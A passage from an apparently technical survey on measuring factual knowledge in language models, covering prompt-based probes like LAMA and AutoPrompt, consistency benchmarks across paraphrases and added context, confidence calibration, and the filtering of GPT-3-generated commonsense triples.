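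### Answers that come from the prompt alone

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, examined what BERT-large predicts when the prompt has no subject. They replaced "Steve Jobs was born in _" with "_ was born in _" and recorded the probabilities for the second gap. They also built a test set, WIKI-UNI, which has the same 41 relations as LAMA, but each relation's objects all occur equally often. A model that used facts about each subject should spread its answers much more widely on WIKI-UNI than on LAMA.

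| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts covered by the five commonest correct answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Facts covered by the model's five commonest answers | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| Model's accuracy | 30.4% | 16.5% |

BERT-large gave much the same mix of answers to both sets, with a correlation above 0.8 in more than half of the relations. Its predictions for prompts without a subject were also similar to those for prompts with one, with correlations above 0.6 in more than half of the relations. Cao and colleagues describe this as guided guessing, in which the prompt supplies a set of likely answers and the subject shifts the choice among them.

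I think the word "guessing" goes a little too far for the remaining 16.5 percent.

On WIKI-UNI, the most common correct answer covers, on average, 1.7 percent of a relation's facts, so a model that ignored the subject could score no higher on average. Some of the difference may come from names, which WIKI-UNI doesn't filter. *BEAR* reports that seven of the 41 relations supply over half of WIKI-UNI's facts, so a score pooled over all the facts would mostly reflect those seven.

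The same experiments cast doubt on some of the more accurate prompts. For the city where a person worked, replacing "x used to work in y" with "x was born in y" raised accuracy from 11.0 to 40.3 percent, even though the new prompt asks for a birthplace. With the subject removed, the new prompt's predictions were much closer than the old prompt's to the distribution of correct answers in LAMA. Cao and colleagues found the same pattern in the averages for hand-written, mined and automatically searched prompts, but three averages are weak evidence for a general rule.

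Cao and colleagues also found that giving BERT ten random completed examples, none with the same answer as the question, raised its accuracy from 30.4 to 36.2 percent. To see why, they ranked the correct answer only against candidates of the same type, such as other cities. Its rank rose for 33 percent of the questions, fell for 31 percent and stayed the same for the rest. The examples had shown BERT what type of answer to give but had hardly helped it choose among answers of that type. This is a legitimate use of examples, since a model can have the correct city stored and still answer with a country.

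Adding a retrieved paragraph is more of a problem because it can give away the answer. Doing so raised accuracy to 41.4 percent, but the gain came from the 45 percent of cases where the paragraph contained the answer. In those cases accuracy rose from 34.8 to 64.1 percent, while in the rest it fell by two points. Blanking out the answer lowered overall accuracy only to 35.7 percent, and most of the remaining gain was on paragraphs from which BERT could work out the missing word.

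### Association without meaning

A model might also pick a word that often appears near the subject, regardless of what the sentence says about the two. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested this by inserting "not" into LAMA's prompts. BERT-large completed both "Birds can _" and "Birds cannot _" with "fly". Its probability for Plato rose from 22 percent in "Platonism is named after _" to 79 percent in "Platonism is not named after _" (converted from printed log probabilities, again assuming natural logarithms). On T-REx relations where many subjects can share an object, the top answer was the same with and without "not" 45 percent of the time.

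Few texts mention where someone was not born, so BERT had little chance to learn from such sentences. A model can store the fact that birds fly and still handle "cannot" badly. Still, the result shows that a correct answer to the ordinary prompt is weak evidence that the model used the whole sentence.

In a second experiment, Kassner and Schütze took questions that BERT-large had answered correctly and put a misleading word in front of them. These are the losses on the same group of relations, starting from 100 percent:

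| Word in front of the prompt | Example before "Munich is located in _" | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | "Dinosaurs?" | 22.1 |
| Correct answer to another question about the relation | "Somalia?" | 48.3 |
| Wrong answer that BERT had ranked highly | "Prussia?" | 59.9 |
| The same, followed by 20 neutral sentences | "Prussia?" and remarks such as "Good to know." | 41.2 |

For birthplaces in Google-RE, adding a highly ranked wrong answer to the query lowered BERT's accuracy by 99.5 points. BERT had produced all these facts without the extra word, so the failures don't prove that the facts are missing, but they suggest that many of the correct answers had scored only slightly above the alternatives.

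Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to estimate how much BERT relies on such associations. They counted how often subjects and objects share a sentence in its training text, then compared the object found most often with each subject to the next most frequent one. Some of their prompts used the wrong relation, such as "Safari was sold to _". The chance that BERT-base would predict an object rose by an estimated 18.5 percentage points if it was the object found most often with the subject, 12.4 points if it was the one found most often with the prompt's wording, and only 3.0 points if the exact sentence was in the training text. The researchers didn't retrain BERT on altered text, so these estimates depend on their having accounted for every other relevant influence.

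### Prompts that learn the facts

Hand-written prompts can't learn from training facts, but optimized prompts can. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, searched for prompts made of the subject, five or seven "trigger" tokens and the gap. The trigger tokens are the same for every subject in a relation, and the search improves them one at a time. For each position it selects the $k$ most promising replacements from the vocabulary $V$,

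$$V_{\text{cand}}=\underset{w\in V}{\text{top-}k}\left[\mathbf w^{\top}\nabla\log p(y\mid x_{\text{prompt}})\right],$$

where $\mathbf w$ is the vector that represents token $w$ at the model's input. The gradient $\nabla$ shows how the log probability of the correct object $y$ would change with the vector at that position, so the product estimates the benefit of each replacement. The software then tries the $k$ candidates in the model and keeps the best.

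AutoPrompt raised BERT-base's accuracy to 43.3 percent, compared with 34.1 percent for the best single prompts of Jiang and colleagues. It used up to 1,000 training facts per relation, none of which were in the test. The prompts it produced are rarely grammatical. For the position an athlete plays, the trigger tokens were "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive". Shin and colleagues excluded proper nouns and all answers in the training facts from the prompts, to keep the search from adding common answers to them.

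Zhong and colleagues went further with OptiPrompt, which doesn't require the prompt to consist of real tokens. It adjusts the input vectors directly by gradient descent, with the model's own parameters fixed, to minimize

$$\mathcal L_r=-\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{(s,o)\in D_r}\log P\big(o\mid t_r(s)\big),$$

where $D_r$ holds the training pairs for relation $r$ and $t_r(s)$ is the prompt with subject $s$ filled in. Each vector in BERT-base has 768 numbers, so a prompt with five vectors has 3,840 adjustable numbers, compared with about 40 weights per relation in the ensemble of Jiang and colleagues. Starting from the vectors of the hand-written prompts, OptiPrompt reached 48.6 percent.

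Such prompts could learn some test answers from the training facts, even though knowing that Dante was born in Florence reveals nothing about the birthplace of John Donne. Zhong and colleagues tested this with a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple program that learns which words in a subject's name go with which objects. Trained on the same facts without a language model, it got 24.6 percent of LAMA right. For the relation "member of" it got 59.6 percent, apparently by learning, for example, that an organization with "football" in its name belongs to FIFA.

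They then optimized prompts on a copy of BERT with randomly reset parameters. This copy stores no facts, so any correct answers must come from the facts used to optimize the prompts. (Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes rest on a similar idea.) OptiPrompt still found prompts that produced correct answers, mostly by making the model give the most common object. AutoPrompt got nothing right on this copy, but it got some answers right on another copy in which only the input token vectors were random.

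AutoPrompt's score of zero on a random network doesn't rule out that its prompts learn answers from the training examples, because a random network is hard to optimize. On the normal BERT, its prompts for six relations made the model give the most common training answer more than 95 percent of the time. Although AutoPrompt barred the answers themselves from its prompts, the prompt for the position a person held contained the word "consecrated" and produced "bishop" for every subject in the test.

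### What is left of the lower bound

Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA's 34,039 facts into easy ones, which at least one of three controls predicts, and hard ones, which none predicts. The controls are the Naive Bayes classifier, a BERT with random parameters trained on the same facts, and a BERT with random input vectors trained the same way.

| BERT-base's accuracy on | Hand-written prompts | Best single prompts of Jiang and colleagues | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
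|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard facts (23,493) | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| Easy facts (10,546) | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
| All facts | 31.1% | 34.1% | 42.2% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt gained 26.7 points over the hand-written prompts on easy facts but only 2.4 on hard ones. OptiPrompt gained 8.7 points on the hard facts, so it probably recovered some facts that the other prompts missed. AutoPrompt's total is slightly lower here because Zhong and colleagues reran its published prompts.

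The lower bound survives in a weaker form. Let $F(t)$ again be the facts a model gets right with prompt $t$, $K$ the facts it has stored, and $G$ the facts that something other than stored knowledge could get right. Then

$$|F(t)\setminus G|\le|K|.$$

If we count only the hard facts, OptiPrompt's correct answers cover roughly 23 percent of LAMA instead of 48.6 percent. This may leave out some stored knowledge, because BERT may have stored many of the easy facts too. But the three controls find only part of $G$. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a better learner might predict some of the hard facts from the training data, and a pretrained model can also guess from names in ways that a random one can't. The hard score is therefore a much better estimate of what BERT has stored than the total, but it doesn't guarantee that every fact it counts was stored.

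### Which problems remain with current models

A plain question to a chat model uses no optimized prompt, so the last of these problems arises only if someone tunes the wording on known answers. The other problems depend on the questions and can affect any model.

Left-to-right models guess from names as well. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 facts that earlier research had treated as known to GPT-2 XL because it completed them correctly. They judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on cues such as names, and that 365 of the facts were too obscure for the model to have memorized. They also gave GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models prompts about invented people. All three models made thousands of predictions that stayed the same across paraphrases, even though there was no fact to recall, so a stable answer does not prove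 that a model has stored the fact.

In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models plain questions and changed only the subject's name. Pythia-12B, an open model, correctly called Stan Coveleski a baseball player but called "Stan Covaleski", a common misspelling, an actor. Every type of model they tested, including GPT-4o-mini, switched between right and wrong answers on some questions when the name changed. This is consistent with guessing from names, but a model may instead have stored the fact and failed to connect it with an unfamiliar name.

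Misleading associations also affect models newer than BERT. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models on 2,925 questions with two candidate scientists. The paper suggests that a scientist's association with an institution, award or field can override the condition that decides the question. A simple preference for the more famous scientist doesn't explain the errors, because in every setting the models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was more famous. In the setting labelled GPT-high, for example, the error rate was 8.2 percent in those cases and 13.5 percent in the others.

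GPT-4o showed less sign of falling back on one common answer in *NameBERT* (2026), which looked at 1,041 questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA that have a person's name as the answer. The model got 33.6 percent right, and the names in its wrong answers had roughly the same mix of national origins as the correct ones, so it wasn't replacing every forgotten name with an English one. But the overall mix can't show whether it guessed the right nationality on any particular question.

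Test designers can make guessing less likely to succeed. Gekhman and colleagues mark relations by how easy their answers are to guess. A capital city is easier to guess than a spouse, for example, because there are only about 200 capitals but billions of possible spouses. They also drop questions that contain their own answer. *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* sets each correct answer against 99 wrong ones from the same relation, so a random guess succeeds 1 percent of the time, though a guess based on the subject's name could do much better.

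### A short checklist

- Remove questions that contain their own answer, and favour relations with many possible answers.
- Score the commonest answer on the same facts, and report the macro average beside the micro average.
- Repeat the question without the subject, and with an invented name of similar origin. If the answer stays the same, the original success is weak evidence of a stored fact.
- Ask about a different relation that takes the same type of answer, such as where the person died instead of where they were born.
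- Make sure that no example or added text contains the answer or makes it easy to work out.
- If training facts helped to choose or tune the prompts, give the same facts to a simple classifier and a model with random parameters, and report separately the accuracy on facts that neither can predict.

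## Measuring how much answers change with wording and context

Consistency measures how often a model's answers to different wordings agree. If a model gives answers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ to $n$ wordings of one question, its consistency on that question is the share of pairs that match:

$$C=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathbb 1[a_i=a_j].$$

Suppose three models each answer four wordings of "Who developed DirectX?"

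| Model | Answers | Correct | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Microsoft, Microsoft, Microsoft, Intel | 75% | 50% |
| B | Intel, Intel, Intel, Intel | 0% | 100% |
| C | Microsoft, Intel, IBM, Sony | 25% | 0% |

Four answers make six pairs. Model A answers Microsoft three times, so only three of its six pairs match and its consistency is 50 percent, even though three of its four answers are correct. Model B gives the same wrong answer every time, so its consistency is 100 percent.

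Some researchers compare grades instead of answers. Model C would then score 50 percent, because its three different wrong answers all count as "incorrect". Faghih and colleagues compare grades, with "not attempted" as a third grade. On SimpleQA, GPT-3.5 was right on 9.1 percent of questions in their original wording and on 6.8 percent using the majority grade across different wordings of each question. The two grades differed on 21.8 percent of questions, although accuracy changed by only 2.3 percentage points. At most 15.9 percent of questions (9.1 plus 6.8) can have switched into or out of "correct", so at least 5.9 percent must have switched between "incorrect" and "not attempted".

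### ParaRel and its correction

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, an early test of consistency with 328 wordings of 38 LAMA relations. The researchers took some wordings from prompts that Jiang and colleagues had collected, leaving out incorrect paraphrases, found others in Wikipedia, and wrote the rest. Graduate students then judged a sample of the paraphrases, mixed with sentence pairs that were not paraphrases. They agreed with the researchers on 95.5 percent of the paraphrases and 98.3 percent of the other pairs.

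The researchers measured consistency on the 31 relations in which each subject has a single correct object, and they restricted the models' answers to the relation's objects. Even with this help, BERT-large, the most consistent model, was only 61.1 percent consistent. It got 48.1 percent of facts right with LAMA's wording but only 29.5 percent right under every wording tested. Always giving a relation's most common object would be 100 percent consistent and 23.1 percent accurate.

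ParaRel listed more than one right answer for some facts, such as both Sony and Nintendo as the producer of the SNES-CD. In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) removed such duplicates, which left 21,830 facts in 30 relations. BERT-large scored almost the same on this corrected version, ParaRel*, so the duplicates hadn't caused the model's inconsistency.

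| Model on ParaRel* | Correct with LAMA's wording | Consistency | Correct with every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48% | 60% | 29% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 67% | 67% | 36% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | 75% | 71% | 43% |
| Atlas-base, without retrieval | 41% | 60% | 24% |
| Atlas-base, with retrieval | 80% | 74% | 42% |

Atlas retrieves 20 Wikipedia passages before it answers. With these passages, its small version was slightly more consistent than the largest LLaMA, but it still answered correctly under every wording for fewer than half the facts.

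Part of the remaining inconsistency comes from the test. In 12 of the 30 relations the possible answers overlap, so a model that answers "Glasgow" to one wording and "Scotland" to another counts as inconsistent, although both can be true. Some templates are also awkward, such as "died at Edinburgh". Hagström and colleagues found that both problems affected the consistency of every model they tested. They still think a model should cope with mildly awkward wording, which seems fair because users write awkward questions too.

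### Many more wordings

ParaRel has about nine wordings per relation, many of them similar. To get more variety, Zhao and colleagues wrote five templates by hand for each of LAMA's 41 relations, had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times, and removed poor results. They also added alternative names for the subjects. The resulting dataset, MyriadLAMA, has 4,100 templates and about 6.5 million prompts.

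The BELIEF benchmark draws a random set of prompts 50,000 times and records how much accuracy varies between draws. With four random examples in the prompt, Llama3-8B's accuracy differed by 20 points between the best and worst draws. Using examples from the same relation reduced the gap to 12 points.

Consistency is far lower than on ParaRel. BERT-large scores 17 percent, probably because it can answer with any token in its vocabulary and because the wordings differ more. Llama3-8B scores 2.4 percent when the prompt contains only an instruction, and 40 percent with four examples that use the same template as the question.

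The 2.4 percent is too low to take at face value. Llama3-8B answered 34 percent of these prompts correctly, so if every fact had one right answer, written the same way each time, at least about 12 percent of pairs would have to match ($0.34^2$). But BELIEF counts an answer as correct if the right words appear anywhere in it, and counts two answers as a match only if one contains the whole of the other, so two sentences that both name the right country can count as a mismatch. Correct answers can also differ because some facts have several accepted answers. The examples probably raised the score partly by teaching the model to reply with a single word.

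Zhao and colleagues also compared Llama models with and without instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. The tuned models followed the instructions better but recalled fewer facts. Tuning may have erased the missing facts or only made them harder to draw out with these prompts.

### Whether the model or the scoring is at fault

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in published results comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. The templates changed the instructions or the answer format (letters or numbers, for example) but not the task itself.

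They scored the answers in two ways. The older method varies by benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, it takes the option the model gives the highest probability, and for some open questions, it counts the words the response shares with the reference answer. The other method uses a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, as a judge to grade each response against the correct answer.

The choice of scoring method made a large difference on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science. With the older scoring, accuracy for Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models was also much more consistent across templates with the judge, with an average rank correlation of 0.92 instead of 0.30. On the mathematics benchmark, where the older scoring already recognized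 equivalent expressions, the two methods gave nearly the same correlation (0.96), so well-designed rules can evidently produce consistent rankings too.

Human annotators then graded answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73 percent of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect, which Hua and colleagues take as further evidence that templates matter little. For the other 27 percent, however, the answers were correct under some templates and incorrect under others.

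On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1-mini's results agreed across templates for 88 percent of questions, and six of the 50 changed. This figure makes the model sound more stable than it is. Faghih and colleagues found that it gets only about 16 percent of SimpleQA questions right, or eight in 50, so most of the agreement must come from questions it got wrong every time.

Language models used as judges can themselves be sensitive to wording. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judge models the same items under two equivalent instructions, and ran each instruction twice to measure how often a judge disagreed with itself without any rewording. Beyond that baseline, rewording the instruction lowered agreement by an average of 5.7 points when judges decided whether a statement was true and 18.1 points when they rated a summary's coherence.

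This weakens the case for model judges less than it might seem. The judges in *JudgeSense* had to rely on their own knowledge to decide whether a statement was true, whereas the judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* was given the correct answer, which probably made its task easier and more stable. Hua and colleagues also got nearly the same results when they replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini.

Rigid scoring therefore seems to explain most of the large swings in average accuracy, at least on multiple-choice tests. This fits with Calderon and colleagues' finding that rewording had no significant effect. But rigid scoring doesn't explain why individual answers change. When Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions themselves, many still received different grades, even with a model as grader and no randomness in the choice of tokens.

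### Rewording, reversal and false hints

A single sensitivity score combines kinds of change that affect models very differently. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds separately on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the most damaging change to spelling or spacing lowered scores by 6.5 points on average, and the most damaging paraphrase lowered them by 0.4. For GPT-5, with its reasoning set to the minimum, the drops were 9.3 and 5.7 points. A model wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suspect that this may have made some questions easier by standardizing their language.

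They also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. If $p_i$ is the share of versions of question $i$ that the model answers correctly, the total variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(p_i)+\operatorname{mean}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big].$$

The first term is the variance between easy and hard questions, and the second is the variance within each question across its versions. A model that gets half the questions right in every version and the other half wrong in every version has an accuracy of 50 percent, with all its variance in the first term. A model that gets every question right in half its versions has the same accuracy, but all its variance is in the second term. The second term made up more than a quarter of the variance for the two commercial models and about half for most open ones. These shares are upper limits on the effect of changing the version, because each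 prompt ran only once and the second term also includes random variation.

In *PROOF*, Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues (2026) gave 18 open models 18,486 multiple-choice questions based on facts from Wikidata, each under nine different instructions. One question asks where Solomon Mikhoels was assassinated, and the answer is Minsk. Every question includes the options "I don't know" and "No correct option".

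Among the neutral instructions, asking for a concise answer had the largest effects. It lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy by 26.5 points and raised Granite 3.3 8B's by 14.8. Changes this large may partly reflect how readily a model picks "I don't know". A smaller Qwen model picked that option so often that it scored below chance.

For 1,272 facts, *PROOF* also includes a reverse question, which gives the object and asks for the subject. Twelve of the 18 models were clearly better at naming the object, by up to about 7 points, and one was clearly better at naming the subject. For the most accurate model, Qwen3.6-27B, the difference was less than a point.

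Two of the instructions named a wrong option, such as Yakutsk for the Mikhoels question, and told the model to verify the claim. The more damaging one turned between 9 and 79 percent of correct answers into incorrect ones, depending on the model. But models often did not adopt the suggested option. When the instruction attributed it to an expert, Llama-3-8B lost 72 percent of its correct answers but switched to that option less than 1 percent of the time. Some models switched to "I don't know", "No correct option" or an unrelated wrong answer. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore count answers that follow the hint separately from other errors.

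### Using consistency to judge confidence

If a model's answers vary with the wording, it should probably be less confident in them. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested this with 7,731 facts and five templates per relation. They compared how often each model was right with its confidence, meaning the probability it gives its answer among the available options. A model is well calibrated if answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time.

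Most models were overconfident with one template, and masked models like BERT especially so. The best correction was to add up the confidence from the templates that gave the chosen answer $\hat y$ and divide by all five:

$$C_{\text{average}}(\hat y)=\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}\mathbb 1[\tilde y_i=\hat y]\;c_i,$$

where $\tilde y_i$ is the answer under template $i$ and $c_i$ the confidence in it. If three templates give Afghanistan as a person's place of death with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the other two give Iran, the combined confidence in Afghanistan is 0.48. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 15.4 to 2.4 points for OPT-6.7B, a left-to-right model, and from 45.4 to 21.8 points for BERT-base. Kissling and colleagues choose as the final answer the one with the lowest confidence under a single template, which is an unusual rule, so a majority answer might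 be calibrated differently.

Adding context may be a better test of whether an answer is correct than rewording the question. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put neutral sentences before a question and measured how much the answers changed. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they stated that an artist might release an EP in any year. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, where 50 percent is chance level. Averaged over 16 models on factual questions, stability under added context scored 82 percent, agreement between repeated answers to the same prompt 79 percent, and agreement between paraphrases 77 percent. The models' stated confidence was no better than guessing, at 49 percent. The lead over repetition is small, and each question took 30 samples with the added sentences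 and 30 without.

### Related questions

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, test for the coherence that Fierro and colleagues found missing from most work on stored knowledge. For each target question they collected about eight others, on matters that the answer presupposes, implies or is otherwise connected with. Their score multiplies the model's success rate on the target, $p^*$, by the geometric mean of its success rates on the $m$ related questions:

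$$S=p^*\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}p_i\right)^{1/m}.$$

If the model always gets the target right and gets three related questions right 90, 90 and 40 percent of the time, the score is 0.69. If it never gets one of the related questions right, the score is zero, which is a severe penalty if that question is obscure.

Xu and colleagues began with 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. Misleading context, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer, reduced its accuracy on these questions to 33.8 percent, so perfect agreement between repeated answers did not mean they would withstand such context. The score for related questions better predicted which answers would survive. In a test with misleading speakers, the same model lost 17.6 points on the 35 percent of facts with the highest scores and 28.8 points on the 35 percent with the lowest. Three other models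 showed similar differences. Because losses were substantial even among the high-scoring facts, a high score indicates that an answer is less fragile but doesn't guarantee that it will survive.

### What a false correction does to later answers

A model that gives in to a false correction may still be able to produce the fact later. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj developed a test for this, called Knowledge Answer Divergence, in *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026). The test uses a fact only if the model first answers two wordings of the question correctly. A simulated user then contradicts the model, asserts a specific wrong answer, insists on it and finally appeals to an authority. As soon as the model adopts the wrong answer, the software saves the conversation and tries several independent continuations from that point.

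Llama 3.2 3B passed the two-wording requirement on 313 of 1,500 questions and gave in to a false correction on 300 of those. In a more tightly controlled test, the researchers took 46 conversations in which it had given in and ended each with the same request to answer from its own knowledge. The model answered 16 of the 46 questions correctly when the full conversation was kept, and 42 when it was replaced with a neutral history containing only the original question and an acknowledgement. The model's parameters were the same both times, so the false correction had not erased the facts.

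The effect did not hold in general across models. The corresponding differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models were not statistically reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons. Among six larger models accessed through online services, 87 conversations ended in a false answer. The models then answered correctly 79 times with the conversation kept and 75 times in a fresh one.

Failing to return to the right answer also doesn't mean the model still endorses the wrong one. In an earlier set of 126 continuations that kept the full conversation, the model answered correctly in 68, repeated the false answer in only 20, hedged or declined in 36, and gave some other answer in two. Dutta and colleagues therefore report these outcomes separately.

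### A procedure for testing consistency

The first step is to repeat one wording unchanged, because a model may give different answers even at settings meant to remove randomness, and this noise should not count as sensitivity to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues subtract a judge's agreement with itself on the same wording from its agreement across wordings. They do not interpret the difference if self-agreement is below 90 percent, because when a judge already contradicts itself, a change of wording has little room to reduce its agreement further.

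Five wordings per question are probably enough to estimate a model's average consistency over many facts, but claims about individual facts require more. A model that fails under one in five reasonable wordings of a question will still succeed on all of five randomly chosen wordings 33 percent of the time ($0.8^5$), and on all of ten 11 percent of the time. Hua and colleagues ranked models on ARC-Challenge using 12 templates and got much the same result as with more than 100.

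Researchers then need to check that each paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original question. Faghih and colleagues discard paraphrases that share 80 percent or more of their words with the original, since such small changes test very little. They then use a model to judge whether both versions request exactly the same information, and a second program to check that each version implies the other. Reviewers of about 1,250 of the surviving pairs agreed that the meaning was the same in 92 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. The remaining errors are enough to matter if a model's inconsistency is only a few percent, so a person should read the paraphrases behind any surprising result. Including some pairs with different meanings, as in the ParaRel study, helps test whether reviewers notice the difference.

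Different kinds of change should have separate scores. For the question "What is the capital of France?", they might look like this:

| Change | Example | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Answer in one word." | Correct answers and refusals |
| Question wording | "Which city is France's capital?" | Matching answers |
| Typing errors | "What is the captial of France?" | Matching answers |
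| Direction | "Which country has Paris as its capital?" | Correct answers in each direction |
| Neutral context | A sentence about capitals in general | Matching answers |
| False hint | "I'm fairly sure it's Lyon." | Switches to Lyon, apart from other errors |

Paraphrases designed to make a model fail also belong in a separate category. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a small model to write them, and counts a question as failed if any of five paraphrases gets a wrong answer. This is a good way to find weak spots, but it will overstate how often ordinary users run into them.

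Results should include both average accuracy across wordings and consistency, which is how often the model gives the same answer to different wordings of a question. The share of facts that the model gets right with every wording is also useful, but it should be reported with the number of wordings, because adding wordings can lower that share and never raise it. Average consistency has no such built-in trend, so it is easier to compare between studies. Consistency should be measured on the answers themselves and not only on whether they are correct, and the report should state whether "Glasgow" and "Scotland" count as a match. It is also worth calculating consistency separately for the facts that the model gets right at least once, because otherwise a model that repeats the same wrong answers will look more reliable than it is.

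## Generating a large body of knowledge from a model and filtering it

Unlike the tests described so far, bulk generation doesn't start from a list of questions. The commonsense collection by West and colleagues is a detailed example.

### From 100 events to 6.46 million triples

West and colleagues modelled their collection on ATOMIC, a set of commonsense triples that paid workers had written. Each triple links an event to an inference. They used the seven ATOMIC relations that concern causes and effects:

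| Relation | Example generated by GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| How others see X | X takes care of a monkey, so X seems kind |
| How X feels | X is not well liked, so X feels lonely |
| What follows | X starts running, so X gets in shape |
| What X intends | X takes a new job to be self-sufficient |
| What X wants next | X and Y argue, so X wants to avoid Y |
| What X needed first | X learns to type fast, having taken typing lessons |
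| What could hinder it | X sings a song, unless X forgets the lyrics |

The first step was to generate events with GPT-3. Each prompt was a numbered list of ten events, drawn at random from 100 that had been selected from ATOMIC to avoid bad grammar and overlap. The list broke off after "11." so that GPT-3 would continue it. This produced 165,000 distinct events, compared with 6,200 in ATOMIC.

The second step used a separate prompt for each relation, worded so that the relation was clear from the language. This is the template for what X needed first:

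```
What needs to be true for this event to take place?
(earlier numbered examples)
Event 10: X goes jogging
Prerequisites: For this to happen, X needed to wear running shoes
(the new event follows)
Event 11: X looks at flowers
Prerequisites: For this to happen,
```

"Prerequisites" and "For this to happen" both steer GPT-3 towards something that comes before the event. The actual prompts used ordinary first names instead of X, which improved the results.

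GPT-3 generated ten inferences for each event and relation, about 11.6 million in total. Removing duplicates and fragments left 6.46 million triples. The largest version of GPT-3 would have cost too much, so a smaller one called Curie was used. West and colleagues put the total cost at about $6,000, or a tenth of a cent per triple. They estimate that the 609,000 ATOMIC triples for the same relations cost about $40,000, or 6 cents each.

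### The critic

Many of the generated triples were wrong. West and colleagues trained the critic, which filters them out, on workers' judgements of 10,000 random triples. The critic is a version of RoBERTa, a masked model similar to BERT. It scores each triple, and a cutoff turns the score into a decision $A(x)$, which is 1 if the critic keeps triple $x$ and 0 if it rejects it. The filtered generator is the product

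$$P_{\text{filtered}}(x)\propto P_{\text{GPT-3}}(x\mid p)\cdot A(x),$$

where $p$ is the prompt. Suppose GPT-3 would produce four inferences with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and the critic rejects the second. Its probability becomes zero, and dividing the others by their sum of 70 percent gives 57, 29 and 14 percent. In practice, the researchers simply deleted the rejected triples. The critic can therefore remove statements but can't add any that the prompts failed to draw out.

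Three workers then rated each triple in random samples from the collections. The last column gives the size of each collection multiplied by its acceptance rate.

| Collection | Triples | Accepted | Acceptable triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.61 million | 86.8% | 0.5 million |
| GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.46 million | 78.5% | 5.1 million |
| GPT-3, mildest filter | 5.1 million | 88.4% | 4.5 million |
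| GPT-3, second filter | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 4.0 million |
| GPT-3, third filter | 3.0 million | 95.3% | 2.9 million |
| GPT-3, strictest filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 2.4 million |

The strictest filter removes about 1.3 million unacceptable triples and 2.7 million acceptable ones. The mildest filter is much more efficient, since more than half of what it removes is unacceptable. Of the additional triples removed between the last two rows, roughly nine in ten are acceptable. Losing them may be reasonable if the goal is clean training data, but anyone who used the filtered collection to estimate what GPT-3 can produce would miss more than half of it.

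Some rejected triples pair an event with an inference that contradicts it, such as X being unable to find a shirt and therefore wearing it. Others contain an odd event, such as a fire in the bath. A version of the critic given only the event achieved nearly half of the full critic's improvement over random ranking, which means that much of the filtering removes strange events regardless of the inference attached to them.

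The filter also accounts for much of GPT-3's lead over the human writers. In a smaller experiment, West and colleagues trained a separate critic for each source, including ATOMIC. When each critic kept the best 30 percent, workers accepted 90 percent of the triples from both GPT-3 and ATOMIC. GPT-3 did better than ATOMIC when the critics kept only 20 percent, but that comparison is based on about 60 triples from each source.

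### A student that outscored its teacher

West and colleagues next trained GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model, on the generated triples. Models trained on ATOMIC in this way are called COMET. Workers rated the inferences each model produced for 1,000 combinations of an event and a relation:

| Model | Accepted |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL without this training | 45.1% |
| GPT-3 | 73.3% |
| GPT-2 XL trained on the unfiltered triples | 78.4% |
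| GPT-2 XL trained on the human-written triples | 81.5% |
| GPT-2 XL trained on the strictly filtered triples | 87.5% |

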